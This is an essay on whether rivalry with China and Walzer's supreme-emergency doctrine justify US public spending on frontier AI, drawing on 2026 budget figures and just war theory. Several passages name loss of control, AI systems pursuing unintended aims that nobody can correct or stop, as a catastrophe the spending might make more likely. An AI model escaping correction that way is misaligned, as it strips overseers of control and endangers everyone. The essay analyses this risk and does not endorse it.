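# National-security necessity and supreme emergency as justifications for state spending on frontier AI

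## The argument from rivalry with China and the spending it defends

Governments often defend public spending on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, on grounds of national security. In the United States, the defence usually rests on rivalry with China. The argument is that China wants the same technology and the country that gets it first may be able to dominate the other, so the United States has no real choice but to spend the money. This is a stronger claim than the usual one for public investment, which is that a project such as a railway is worth its cost. Officials who make the stronger claim are pleading necessity, and philosophers and lawyers have debated for centuries, mostly in relation to war, when that plea succeeds and how much it permits.

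Developers make a frontier system by training a very large neural network, a mathematical model with billions of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers until the model predicts text and other data well. Further rounds of training teach it to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. The same kind of chip runs the finished system for users, so a data centre built for one purpose can serve the other. Two terms for more advanced systems recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it.

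### Five premises and a conclusion

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI may give the state that leads in it a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let that state impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.
2. China may reach that point before the United States does.
3. A Chinese decisive advantage would be a disaster for the United States and its allies.
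4. Public money can prevent this.
5. No safer means would do.
6. Therefore the government must spend the money, whatever the risk.

The claim about decisive advantage is demanding. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race to superintelligence, but they reconstruct the case for it and identify two conditions it depends on. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because a gradual improvement would leave other states time to keep up or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons is not defenseless. The argument in its pure form is therefore about superintelligence, since a lesser advance such as better logistics software would help an army without letting it dominate its rivals.

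Katzke and Futerman also spell out a view that scholars of international relations call defensive realism, in which states act mainly to protect their own survival. On this view, the United States races only to keep an adversary from getting there first. This matters morally because it makes the spending a kind of self-defence, where pleas of necessity are strongest.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from claiming only that China may win, not that it will. Supporters can grant that China is behind and still defend the spending as a form of insurance, just as a modest chance of a ruinous fire justifies a substantial premium to a homeowner. They also cannot wait for proof if it would come only with defeat. Showing that a Chinese lead is unlikely is therefore not enough to answer them.

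Still, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. Suppose the spending lowers the chance of a Chinese decisive advantage by *p*, and that such an advantage would do harm *H*. Suppose it also raises the chance of some other catastrophe by *q*, with harm *K*. That catastrophe might be a war, or a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop them. Leaving the dollar cost aside, the spending reduces expected harm only if *p* × *H* is larger than *q* × *K*. The five premises concern only *p* and *H*, and adding "whatever the risk" to the conclusion leaves out *q* and *K*. A supporter could supply a further premise, that no risk the spending creates comes close to the harm it prevents, but that premise would need its own evidence.

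### Who makes the argument

The best-known official version came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on how economic ties with China affect American security. The Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear that Germany would build one first. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* includes a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from wafer to weights", meaning from the chips to the trained models.

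Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, had given the reasoning for the Commission's recommendation five months earlier, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he predicts that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the same year that a coalition of democracies should "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have since warned about the technology's dangers, and David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, has backed their warnings and the idea of a slowdown, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

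The administration's language has been less precise than Aschenbrenner's. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but its contents, as summarised in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, look more like industrial policy: less regulation, faster construction of computing infrastructure, more exports, and wider distribution of open-source models. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman described the dominant view in Washington as a wish to preserve a general technological lead over China, and insisted that a state can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence. The Action Plan seems to fit that description, but its title can be read as meaning a race to superintelligence, and officials have not been careful to distinguish the two goals.

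The Trump administration's vocabulary adds to the confusion. On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and an executive order of 29 September adopted the term, as the Hindustan Times reported. So the announcement commits the government to leading in AI generally, though a casual reader could mistake it for a declared race to systems that surpass people at nearly everything.

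Clayton has argued plainly for developing AI quickly. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He said that not being first "increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries", whereas being first would put the United States in a better position to address them. In September he had told CNBC that AI was a "national security issue". He rejected a pause because other countries were continuing their work, and KUNR quoted him as saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy".

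These remarks contain a better argument than the slogan about leading the world. Clayton acknowledges the dangers of AI but claims that a country in the lead can handle them more easily. If he is right, a race might lower the risks its critics fear. But his remarks are brief, and he asserts the link between being first and being safe without arguing for it. The Force may yet supply an argument. According to the Hindustan Times, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation, and its reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

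The premise that no safer means would suffice has the least support. Clayton defends it by saying that others will continue regardless. Trump said on 29 September that he does not want to work with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That preference does not supply what the premise needs, which is a reason to think that an agreement would fail.

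### The money and where it stands

The largest sum at issue is in the defence request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. In January, Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion "in these very troubled and dangerous times". The slides of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) open with those words. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025.) The detailed figure for the department is $1.45 trillion, 44 per cent more than the year before.

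The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. This includes $46.0 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which the department calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal", although news reports often present the two figures as separate. Another $6.8 billion would build AI into existing platforms and workflows, $2.3 billion would go to two command and targeting programmes, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, and $2.2 billion would pay for AI research and development. These items add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves about $1.2 billion unitemised.

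The AI Arsenal would replace scattered clusters of GPUs with a shared pool of computing power. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes backbone infrastructure, some capacity that contractors would own and run, computing units in containers for use in the field, and regional centres at home and abroad to support military commands and "a strategic training core". A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would serve the whole federal government, and cited the AI Action Plan as the reason for building it. DefenseScoop reports planned spending of $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027. Since the department describes the $46.0 billion as a multi-year investment, the lower figure may be the first year's share, but that is a guess.

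On 2 December 2026 Trump appealed to Congress to pass the whole request. Without it, he wrote, "we will be placed in a very precarious position", and with it "Nobody will be even close to competing with us". He also claimed that China's military spending, with subsidies, exceeds $4 trillion, the Hindustan Times reported. In April, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had similarly promised to "expand American military dominance for decades to come", according to *$1.5 trillion budget request prioritizes service members, modernization* (Lopez, 2026). The argument from rivalry defends whatever spending will stop China from dominating the United States. The American dominance that Trump and Hegseth seek is a larger aim, which self-defence does not justify.

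As of early December, Congress had enacted none of the request. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion as discretionary money, which passes through the annual spending bills and needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. It asked for the other $350 billion, including all $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal, as mandatory money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass certain budget measures.

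The annual spending bills have moved slowly. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the law firm Akin. The House Appropriations Committee approved a defence bill in June that roughly matched the administration's total. Republican senators published a $1.072 trillion draft in November, but Akin does not expect it to reach the Senate floor. The draft moves almost $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular funding. MeriTalk names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as the beneficiaries, so the AI infrastructure money appears to remain in the reconciliation request.

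The prospects for reconciliation look worse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) judged a party-line bill increasingly unlikely before then because Republicans disagree about its size, although Republican senators adopted a resolution on 10 November urging one. By early December, the $350 billion bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. For now, the AI Arsenal request has no visible route into law.

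The decision to seek all of the money through reconciliation is only limited evidence that the administration doubts national survival depends on it. The administration chose that route partly because of the vote count in the Senate, and the Pentagon has argued that it suits large one-time investments. Still, people who believe that national survival depends on a sum of money do not normally put all of it in the part of the budget least likely to pass. House appropriators also called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", but their objection was that recurring purchases belong in annual bills.

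Private investment is far larger than any of these sums. The biggest American technology companies together spend several hundred billion dollars a year on data centres and chips, while the $46.0 billion would be spread over more than one year. Frontier AI in the United States is a commercial product that the government buys and, to a limited degree, steers. The claim that public money can prevent a Chinese lead therefore depends on what that money adds to the much larger private effort.

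### Five kinds of spending

AI spending covers very different purchases, and the argument from rivalry supports some of them far better than others. The table sorts the items in the two budget documents by purpose, but only approximately, because the Department of War did not design its categories for this comparison.

| Kind of spending | What it is for | Items in the fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
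| Race spending | More capable frontier AI before a rival has it | No item under that name; possibly the "strategic training core" and part of the $2.2 billion for research |
| General computing infrastructure | Data centres, chips and power that can serve many uses | Most of the $46.0 billion AI Arsenal |
| Military use of existing systems | Fitting available AI into planning, intelligence and command | $6.8 billion for integration; $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network |
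| Defence against AI-enabled attack | Protecting networks, infrastructure and forces | Part of the $20.5 billion for cyberspace, which also pays for offensive work |
| Safety and verification research | Keeping AI systems under control; checking whether others keep agreements | No item of its own in the AI breakdown |

The Department of War also asks for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". This item cannot be sorted because the department keeps the details secret.

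Only race spending needs the whole argument. A programme to protect power stations from AI-assisted hackers is worth having if such hackers exist, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence and whether or not China leads. Fitting existing models into military planning is an ordinary procurement decision, with ordinary risks of error and misuse. It also competes for ordinary money. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that two presidential directives of June 2026 ordered rapid adoption of AI, while the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed included no dedicated money for the software. (His company sells such software, as he acknowledges.)

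Computing infrastructure accounts for most of the money and is hard to classify. If the AI Arsenal mainly runs finished models for soldiers and civil servants, hardly any of the $58.5 billion is race spending. If its training core produces models at or beyond the frontier, a large share could be. In the first case, the spending needs no emergency to justify it, but it would do little to stop China from gaining a decisive advantage. In the second, it might help prevent that, but it also brings the dangers of a race, which a defender of the request has to answer for.

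### What a plea of necessity has to show

Just war theory is about when a state may go to war and what it may do while fighting. It has roots in Christian writers such as Augustine and Aquinas, but it also has a large secular literature and is closely related to parts of international law. The theory is useful here because race spending, though not an act of war, shares one feature with the acts the theory was made for: a state exposes other people, including foreigners who have no vote, to a risk of grave harm and claims that its own defence requires it. Where public spending creates no such risk, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough.

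A justified act was the right one to take, while an excused act was wrong although the agent is not fully to blame. A captain who throws the cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm has a justification. If he does it in a panic, in weather the ship could have ridden out, he has at most an excuse. Officials who overestimated China in good faith might one day have a similar excuse, and people might forgive them. But Congress is deciding now whether to spend the money, and a possible excuse is no reason to spend it, so defenders of the spending need a justification.

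A harmful or risky act is necessary only if it is the least harmful way to avert a threat, taking into account how likely each option is to work. If stronger defences or an agreement with China would avert the danger about as reliably and at less risk, spending on the AI race fails this test, however grave the danger is.

Proportionality requires that the harm or risk an act imposes not exceed the harm one can expect it to prevent. An act may be the only way to stop a threat and still be disproportionate, as when a man could save his arm only by killing several bystanders.

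Supreme emergency is the philosopher Michael Walzer's term for a danger so close and terrible that a community may override rules that otherwise bind it absolutely. Walzer treats it as a rare exception to the morality of war, allowed only under strict conditions.

Necessity and proportionality both require weighing the risk an act creates. A government that literally means "whatever the risk" therefore cannot appeal to either, and has to claim something like a supreme emergency.

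## Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency

Walzer set out the doctrine in chapter 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and returned to it in "Emergency Ethics", a 1988 lecture at the United States Air Force Academy. The doctrine is an exception to a rule he defends through most of the book, that soldiers may never deliberately attack civilians. He argues that civilians have a right to their lives, and that a government cannot set that right aside merely because killing them would do some good.

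Philosophers call this kind of view threshold deontology. It holds that some acts are wrong however useful they would be, until the harm at stake passes a very high threshold, after which the consequences determine whether the act is permissible. This test is much harder to meet than proportionality. Suppose bombing a town would kill 1,000 civilians but save 2,000 other people by shortening a war. Walzer would forbid the raid even though it would save more lives than it took, because shortening a war falls far short of the threshold.

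### Closeness and gravity

Winston Churchill described Britain's position in 1939 as a "supreme emergency". Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating for effect, but he finds a serious argument in the phrase. For a supreme emergency to exist, the danger must be both close and "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

Walzer requires the danger to be grave because people who are losing a war nearly always feel desperate. The British politician Stanley Baldwin wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he may have promised. Walzer replies that people sometimes accept death rather than kill the innocent, and that we often think they ought to. A state facing defeat may also be desperate when it stands to lose only some territory or its reputation. Defeat is grave enough only when it threatens something like the enslavement or murder of millions.

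Walzer requires the danger to be close because a distant danger leaves time for other remedies. He says that even a threat as bad as Nazism does not permit attacks on the innocent while other means of fighting and winning remain. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, takes this condition to mean that the danger must be present and real, and must have left leaders with no alternative. Fear of a future danger is not enough.

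Walzer applies the second condition to an episode from the first winter of the war. Germany was importing Swedish iron ore through the coastal waters of neutral Norway, and Churchill, then head of the navy, wanted to lay mines there. Britain did so on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had watched the plan develop for months, invaded Norway the next day. Walzer agrees that defeating Nazism was necessary but denies that Britain had to mine Norwegian waters to do it, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and British leaders were hoping for a quick victory. He calls the operation "a piece of expediency" and says that even when fighting the Nazis, no one may reduce their risks at the expense of innocent people.

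Churchill was sincere, his enemy was as bad as he said, and the disaster he feared very nearly happened a few months later. Walzer still judges the decision by what British leaders knew at the time. His reasoning would therefore not support a defense of AI spending on the grounds that the danger will look obvious in hindsight.

Walzer is less sure why a nation may kill bystanders to save itself when an individual may not. He says the number of lives at stake cannot be the only reason, since large nations would then have greater rights than small ones. He suggests that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is unbearable. He also argues that leaders may sacrifice themselves for a moral rule, but not their fellow citizens. In "Emergency Ethics" he describes what is at stake as a community's "ongoingness",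 the way of life that its members inherit and hand on. He extends the permission to cases where only one nation is threatened, though with "hesitation and worry".

### The bombing of German cities

Britain turned to bombing cities gradually. A directive of June 1940 required aircrews to identify particular targets and aim at them. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command's instructions were simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 its orders were to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Walzer puts the final toll at about 300,000 Germans killed, most of them civilians, and 780,000 seriously injured.

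Walzer dismisses reprisal and revenge as reasons for bombing German cities. (A 1941 opinion poll found that about three-quarters of people in some barely bombed rural counties wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London.) He takes only the military reason seriously. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, and their navigation was poor. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes attacked their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine overall, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon, and they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

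Walzer then imagines himself in charge and supposes that, without the raids, the chance of ever defeating Germany would fall drastically. He calls this a "fantasy" and does not claim it was true. If it was, he says, a leader had to wager a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi victory. The leader must first have studied the case closely, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and even "a reasonable chance of another way" would rule out the bombing. His fear must also be neither hysterical nor self-serving.

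Walzer refuses to put figures on this, but he says the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory seemed without it. The insurance argument for AI spending needs only a modest chance that China will win, but such a chance does not create the kind of emergency Walzer describes, in which a leader sees defeat coming and has almost nothing left to try.

The defence no longer applied once Britain had other ways to win. In July 1942 Churchill said that Russia's resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other possibilities, but he wanted the raids to continue. Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that. Supporters of the later bombing argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer answers that leaders may break the rules to escape a catastrophic defeat, but never to win faster or more completely.

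The end of the emergency is hard to date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* reads Walzer as defending the bombing until roughly the end of 1941, while Walzer himself writes of two terrible years ending in the summer of 1942. The earlier date fits his reasoning better, because the Soviet Union had been fighting Germany since June 1941 and the United States entered the war that December. This uncertainty is a practical problem because emergencies do not end on an announced date, and the officials best placed to notice that one is over are often running the programme it justified.

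### Hiroshima

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 at first seems easier to justify than the raids on Germany. President Truman's military advisers feared that invading Japan would cause up to a million more American casualties, and Japanese losses would have been far higher. In the battle for the island of Okinawa, which had just ended, the Americans had suffered almost 80,000 casualties and nearly all of the 120,000 Japanese defenders had died. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued that no responsible person with a weapon that might prevent such slaughter could have failed to use it.

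Walzer's answer depends on who was going to do the harm. Britain argued in 1940 that if it did not bomb cities, the Nazis would conquer and massacre. Stimson argued that if America did not drop the atomic bomb, it would invade Japan and go on burning Japanese cities. His own government was threatening the slaughter he wanted to avoid. That slaughter also depended on Truman's demand for unconditional surrender from a country that had already lost. Walzer thinks the Americans should have given up that demand, and that they owed the Japanese "an experiment in negotiation" before anything else.

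A state that pleads necessity has not shown that it had no choice if it could reduce the danger by demanding less. A government that only wants to avoid domination by China therefore has a stronger case than one that also insists on dominating China.

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were refugees from Europe, and they urged Roosevelt to start the project because they believed that Germany was working on the same weapon. Walzer treats their fear as a real supreme emergency and does not blame them for starting. The emergency ended in November 1944, when they learned that the Germans had made little progress, but the project continued and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan, which had never posed the same threat. His account suggests that a state can have good reason to begin a dangerous programme and still have no means of stopping it when that reason disappears.

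### Dirty hands and Arthur Harris

Walzer says that a leader who rightly bombs a city in a supreme emergency has also committed murder. In a 1973 article, he had called this predicament "dirty hands", after the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. A politician sometimes ought to do something that is still wrong, and carries guilt for it afterwards.

This sounds like a contradiction. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, describes it more plainly as a conflict between two moral requirements, one of which outweighs the other. The leader should follow the weightier one, but regret for violating the other is still appropriate. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise in order to take an injured stranger to hospital has acted rightly but still owes an apology to the person they let down. On this view, supreme emergency is a justification in the ordinary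 sense, but it leaves the leader with a remaining moral obligation.

Walzer's example of how a country might acknowledge that debt is Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from early 1942. Unlike other well-known commanders, Harris received no peerage after the war, and he left England resentfully for Rhodesia. Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming the dead pilots of Fighter Command but none for the bomber crews, whose losses were far heavier. Walzer concedes that Harris is an imperfect example of dirty hands, because most of the bombing he directed took place when no emergency existed and was simply a crime. He also thinks the snub was unfair, since Harris had carried out his government's policy. But Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, and the failure to honor Harris at least hinted at such an admission.

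This guilt serves a purpose in Walzer's doctrine, because leaders who expect to answer for what they do in an emergency are less likely to declare one casually. So far, the officials who plead necessity for AI spending have described it as an opportunity as well as a duty, rather than as a wrong that circumstances force on them, which fits poorly with the idea of a supreme emergency.

### Rawls's version

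The political philosopher John Rawls adopted the doctrine in "Fifty Years after Hiroshima" (1995) and *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He agreed with Walzer about the main cases. He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities while it stood alone, at least from the fall of France until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in 1941. The destruction of Dresden in 1945 came far too late to be justified in this way. He also thought the United States never faced a supreme emergency in its war with Japan.

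Walzer and Rawls differ over what was at stake. Walzer starts from the survival of a political community, without first asking whether it is liberal. Rawls gives more weight to what Nazism would have done to constitutional democracy and to civilised life everywhere. He also ties the exemption to the right of self-defence, which in his theory belongs to societies that respect human rights and do not attack others, so a government like Hitler's could not claim the exemption however desperate its situation.

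Rawls's version looks more useful to American officials, who can say that they are defending democracy against an authoritarian state. But it also narrows the claim, because a rival does not create a supreme emergency just by being a dictatorship. Nazism threatened to destroy decent political life across a continent. Rawls did not think that militarist Japan posed such a threat, although it was also authoritarian and had waged an extremely brutal war.

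### Who may plead it, and for what

The philosopher C.A.J. Coady objects that Walzer's doctrine favours states. If Britain could kill civilians to save itself, a stateless people facing destruction should have the same permission, and Coady wonders why a huge corporation or a cornered individual should not. Yet each extension makes the exception less rare, and it was tolerable because it was rare. Coady concludes that nobody should have this permission. Primoratz agrees that the doctrine is biased but resists Coady's conclusion. He says that a stateless people can in principle claim the same permission as a state. He gives peoples special standing because a people provides the framework for every part of its members' lives and ties them to a shared past and future. Walzer has since moved somewhat towards this view, and now allows that terrorism by a stateless group might be defensible against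 a threat of genocide.

Another difficulty is that an enemy can also plead supreme emergency. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers this problem and asks whether the stakes must be the end of a society or of a whole civilisation. He responds by reading Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes rise so high that the conditions that make restraint workable have broken down. On this reading, Walzer is not proposing an amendment to the laws of war, which both sides could then invoke.

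That reading of Walzer is attractive, but it would leave governments with little to appeal to. A budget request needs a principle that the government making it is willing to see others use. If fear of a rival's decisive advantage can excuse an American programme from the usual limits, Chinese officials who read promises of lasting American dominance can plead the same fear. Rawls's version would deny them the exemption because it excludes regimes that violate human rights, but they could still act on the same argument.

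Primoratz objects that the threshold is vague. He counts four different descriptions in Walzer's writing: a threat to morality itself, the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, the same fate for one people, and a threat to a community's "survival and freedom". He finds the first unintelligible, since people went on making moral choices even in Nazi and Soviet camps. He considers the last too broad, because it might include a state that loses its independence while its people live on. He also drops enslavement, because it can mean very different things and people can hope to reverse it. He calls the remaining threshold a moral disaster, meaning the extermination of an entire people or its expulsion from its land.

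The argument from rivalry with China depends heavily on which threshold applies. If a threat to political independence is enough, a state with a decisive advantage might well pose one. On Primoratz's narrower threshold, defenders must show that the winner would use its advantage to exterminate or expel a people, which officials have rarely claimed. His threshold is more persuasive when the act to be justified is the mass killing of civilians, but it does not follow that only extermination could justify taking a much smaller risk.

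Primoratz also rejects Walzer's claim that a leader may gamble because certainty is impossible in a crisis. He replies that Walzer considers only how terrible the threat is and forgets how terrible the remedy is. A government that proposes to kill innocent people needs very strong reasons to believe both that the killing will work and that nothing else will. Without them, it must hold back, even in desperate circumstances. This seems right, and it applies to more than bombing, because people who are desperate will try remedies they have little reason to think will work.

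Brian Orend, who has written a book on Walzer, would treat supreme emergency as an excuse. On his view, a nation facing destruction acts wrongly, but we may forgive it because it acts from something close to animal terror. Primoratz points out that governments do not decide this way. Committees weighed the bombing of Germany over many months, using papers and expert advice, and a minister in a state of terror would have been unfit to take part. Legislatures also decide on appropriations bills through deliberation rather than in terror.

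### The absolutists and their critics

Some philosophers think the ban on killing civilians has no exceptions. Stephen Nathanson argues that people will see any frightening situation as a supreme emergency, as many Americans did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so only an absolute rule will restrain them. He adds that Walzer's example fails the strict version of the test, because Britain itself was not facing extermination or enslavement.

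Bellamy argues that the Royal Air Force turned to bombing cities because of its prewar doctrine, not because it had run out of ideas in 1940. Hugh Trenchard, its first head, had been arguing for attacks on the enemy's population since shortly after the First World War, and the service had organised itself around the idea. Another officer, John Slessor, proposed in lectures between 1931 and 1934 that bombers should cut an enemy army's supply lines and support troops on the ground, as American aircraft later did with great effect before the Normandy landings. Had Slessor been in charge, the government would have had other options. Bellamy also argues that the city raids were ineffective, since German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944.

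There is a good reply to part of this argument, since Churchill had to fight in 1940 with the air force that a bad decision in the 1920s had left him. Still, Bellamy shows how a military service can spend twenty years preparing one option and then present it as the only one. His evidence also leaves the doctrine without an undisputed example. Even Primoratz, who accepts a similar exception, calls the bombing campaign an "unmitigated atrocity". If philosophers cannot agree that any government has met the conditions, the next government that claims to meet them should expect doubt.

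Bellamy's theoretical objection is that Walzer contradicts himself. Walzer says that rights stop leaders from trading lives for advantages, then allows the trade when the advantage is large enough, so the rights were conditional all along. Bellamy also worries that others will abuse the exception, citing Serb leaders in the 1990s, who could have said that defeat in Bosnia would lead to massacre. Lund (2011) defends Walzer on both counts in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*. He argues that the exception is tightly limited, and that it is consistent with the importance Walzer attaches to political community and with his belief that moral life contains several kinds of value that no single principle can rank.

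Lund's defence answers the charge that the doctrine is inconsistent better than the charge that it is dangerous. A right can be extremely strong without being unlimited, and most people probably think of rights this way. Whether leaders will respect a narrow exception is a separate question about how governments behave. Primoratz replies more directly to the absolutists that few people on the verge of extermination would agree to forgo the one means that could save them because others might later misuse the precedent. But this reply works only where the extermination is close and the means would succeed.

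### Threats without an aggressor

All these arguments assume that an enemy is attacking. Coleman's restatement of Walzer's conditions in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015) makes this explicit: the state must be the victim of aggression, be about to lose, and face catastrophic violations of human rights if defeated. The United States and China are rivals at peace. A Chinese laboratory does not attack anyone by training a better model, and American officials fear what China might do with it later.

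In *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, Sandin (2008) examines whether Walzer's doctrine could cover what he calls non-antagonistic threats, which are dangers that no aggressor poses, such as a pandemic or an approaching asteroid. He concludes that a version of the doctrine seems to apply to them, but that it is very doubtful whether the doctrine is defensible. The first conclusion is easy to understand, because if the exception is justified by a community's survival, it should not matter much whether the threat is an army or a virus.

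Extending the doctrine in this way would help the race's supporters less than they might expect. Loss of control over AI is also a threat without an aggressor, since the system's makers would not have intended the harm. If such a threat can create a supreme emergency, people who fear it could plead necessity for drastic measures to stop AI development as confidently as others plead it for speeding development up. These opposite policies cannot both be necessary, so deciding between them would require comparing the dangers.

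### From killing to imposing risk

Walzer's cases differ from a budget request in a more basic way. His doctrine lifts a ban on deliberately killing innocent people, whereas a government that pays for frontier AI does not intend to kill anyone. At worst, it imposes a risk of catastrophe that it would be glad to avoid.

On one reading, the doctrine is then irrelevant and ordinary proportionality is enough. Just war theory has long distinguished between harm that people intend and harm that they only foresee. Under the principle of double effect, a pilot may bomb an arms factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, provided that their deaths are not his purpose or his means and are not excessive. Governments also impose unintended risks in peacetime, such as when they license a chemical plant or build a motorway, and they are not expected to prove a supreme emergency first. Bellamy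 is an absolutist about deliberate killing, but he thinks that in an emergency leaders may take greater risks with the lives of enemy civilians, so long as they aim only at military targets.

This is the best reading for supporters of the spending, because they no longer have to show that defeat is close and certain, and a serious danger would justify a serious risk. But they would have to give up the words "whatever the risk" and also accept a duty to reduce the risk. Walzer's version of double effect is stricter than the traditional one. He thinks it is not enough for soldiers not to intend civilian deaths, and requires them to reduce the danger to civilians even when this increases the danger to themselves. An equivalent duty for an AI programme would mean accepting some delay, and some loss of advantage over China, to make the systems safer.

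In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu denies that intention makes so much difference. He argues that people already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill the innocent. If he is right, supreme emergencies are common in almost every modern war, not rare as Walzer intended. His argument concerns deaths that will happen, whereas the deaths from an AI catastrophe may never happen, so applying it to AI requires a further step.

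The Norwegian case is harder for supporters to dismiss. When Britain mined Norway's waters, it did not want to kill Norwegians, but it exposed them to the danger of a German invasion for the sake of its own war. Walzer still insisted that only a supreme emergency could have overridden their rights, because Britain was using people who had not joined the fight and had no say in it. People in Brazil or Kenya are in a similar position if an American AI race raises the chance of a global catastrophe.

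A supporter could answer that Britain violated Norway's territory, whereas data centres in Texas violate nobody's. This distinction is fair but probably insufficient. A country that tested a dangerous virus in a badly sealed laboratory on its own soil would still wrong its neighbours. Whether AI development is like this depends on the size of the risk. Foreigners would surely have a complaint if there were a real chance of it killing them all, but not if there were only a remote chance of a modest accident.

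On the second reading the bar is higher than proportionality, because the people at risk include the community that the spending is supposed to save. British bombs endangered Germans, and if the raids failed Britain was no worse off. If an American programme led to a loss of control, Americans would die with everyone else. Walzer's permission rests entirely on the importance of keeping a community in existence. That importance can justify overriding the rights of outsiders, but not gambling the community's existence in order to save it, since the same value is at stake on both sides. In a passage from "Emergency Ethics" that Primoratz quotes, Walzer describes the end of a community as the greatest loss we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself".

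One objection is that the bar should perhaps be lower when the American public both takes the risk and receives the benefit, since people may normally take larger risks with their own lives than with other people's. A patient with a fatal illness, for example, can reasonably choose an operation that might kill her. But she has agreed to the operation, she knows that she will die without it, and nobody else dies if it goes wrong. American voters can give a kind of consent through Congress, but foreigners and people not yet born cannot.

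So the second reading is partly right. The higher bar is hard to defend when the risk falls on Americans who have had a real say, and the decision then depends on whether racing is more dangerous than not racing. But there is a strong case for something stricter than a simple comparison when the risk falls on anyone else. Proportionality alone would let a state impose a grave risk on the whole world as soon as the state itself estimated that the benefits were slightly greater.

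Walzer discussed a similar problem in his 2006 preface, when he wrote about the invasion of Iraq. He thought the most plausible argument for the war was that containing Saddam Hussein was also costly and risky, so a short war might be better on balance. That calculation favoured war only under optimistic assumptions about its cost. Walzer held that the war's planners were not "morally allowed" that optimism, because they were imposing the risks on other people.

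## Whether a Chinese lead in AI is grave and close enough

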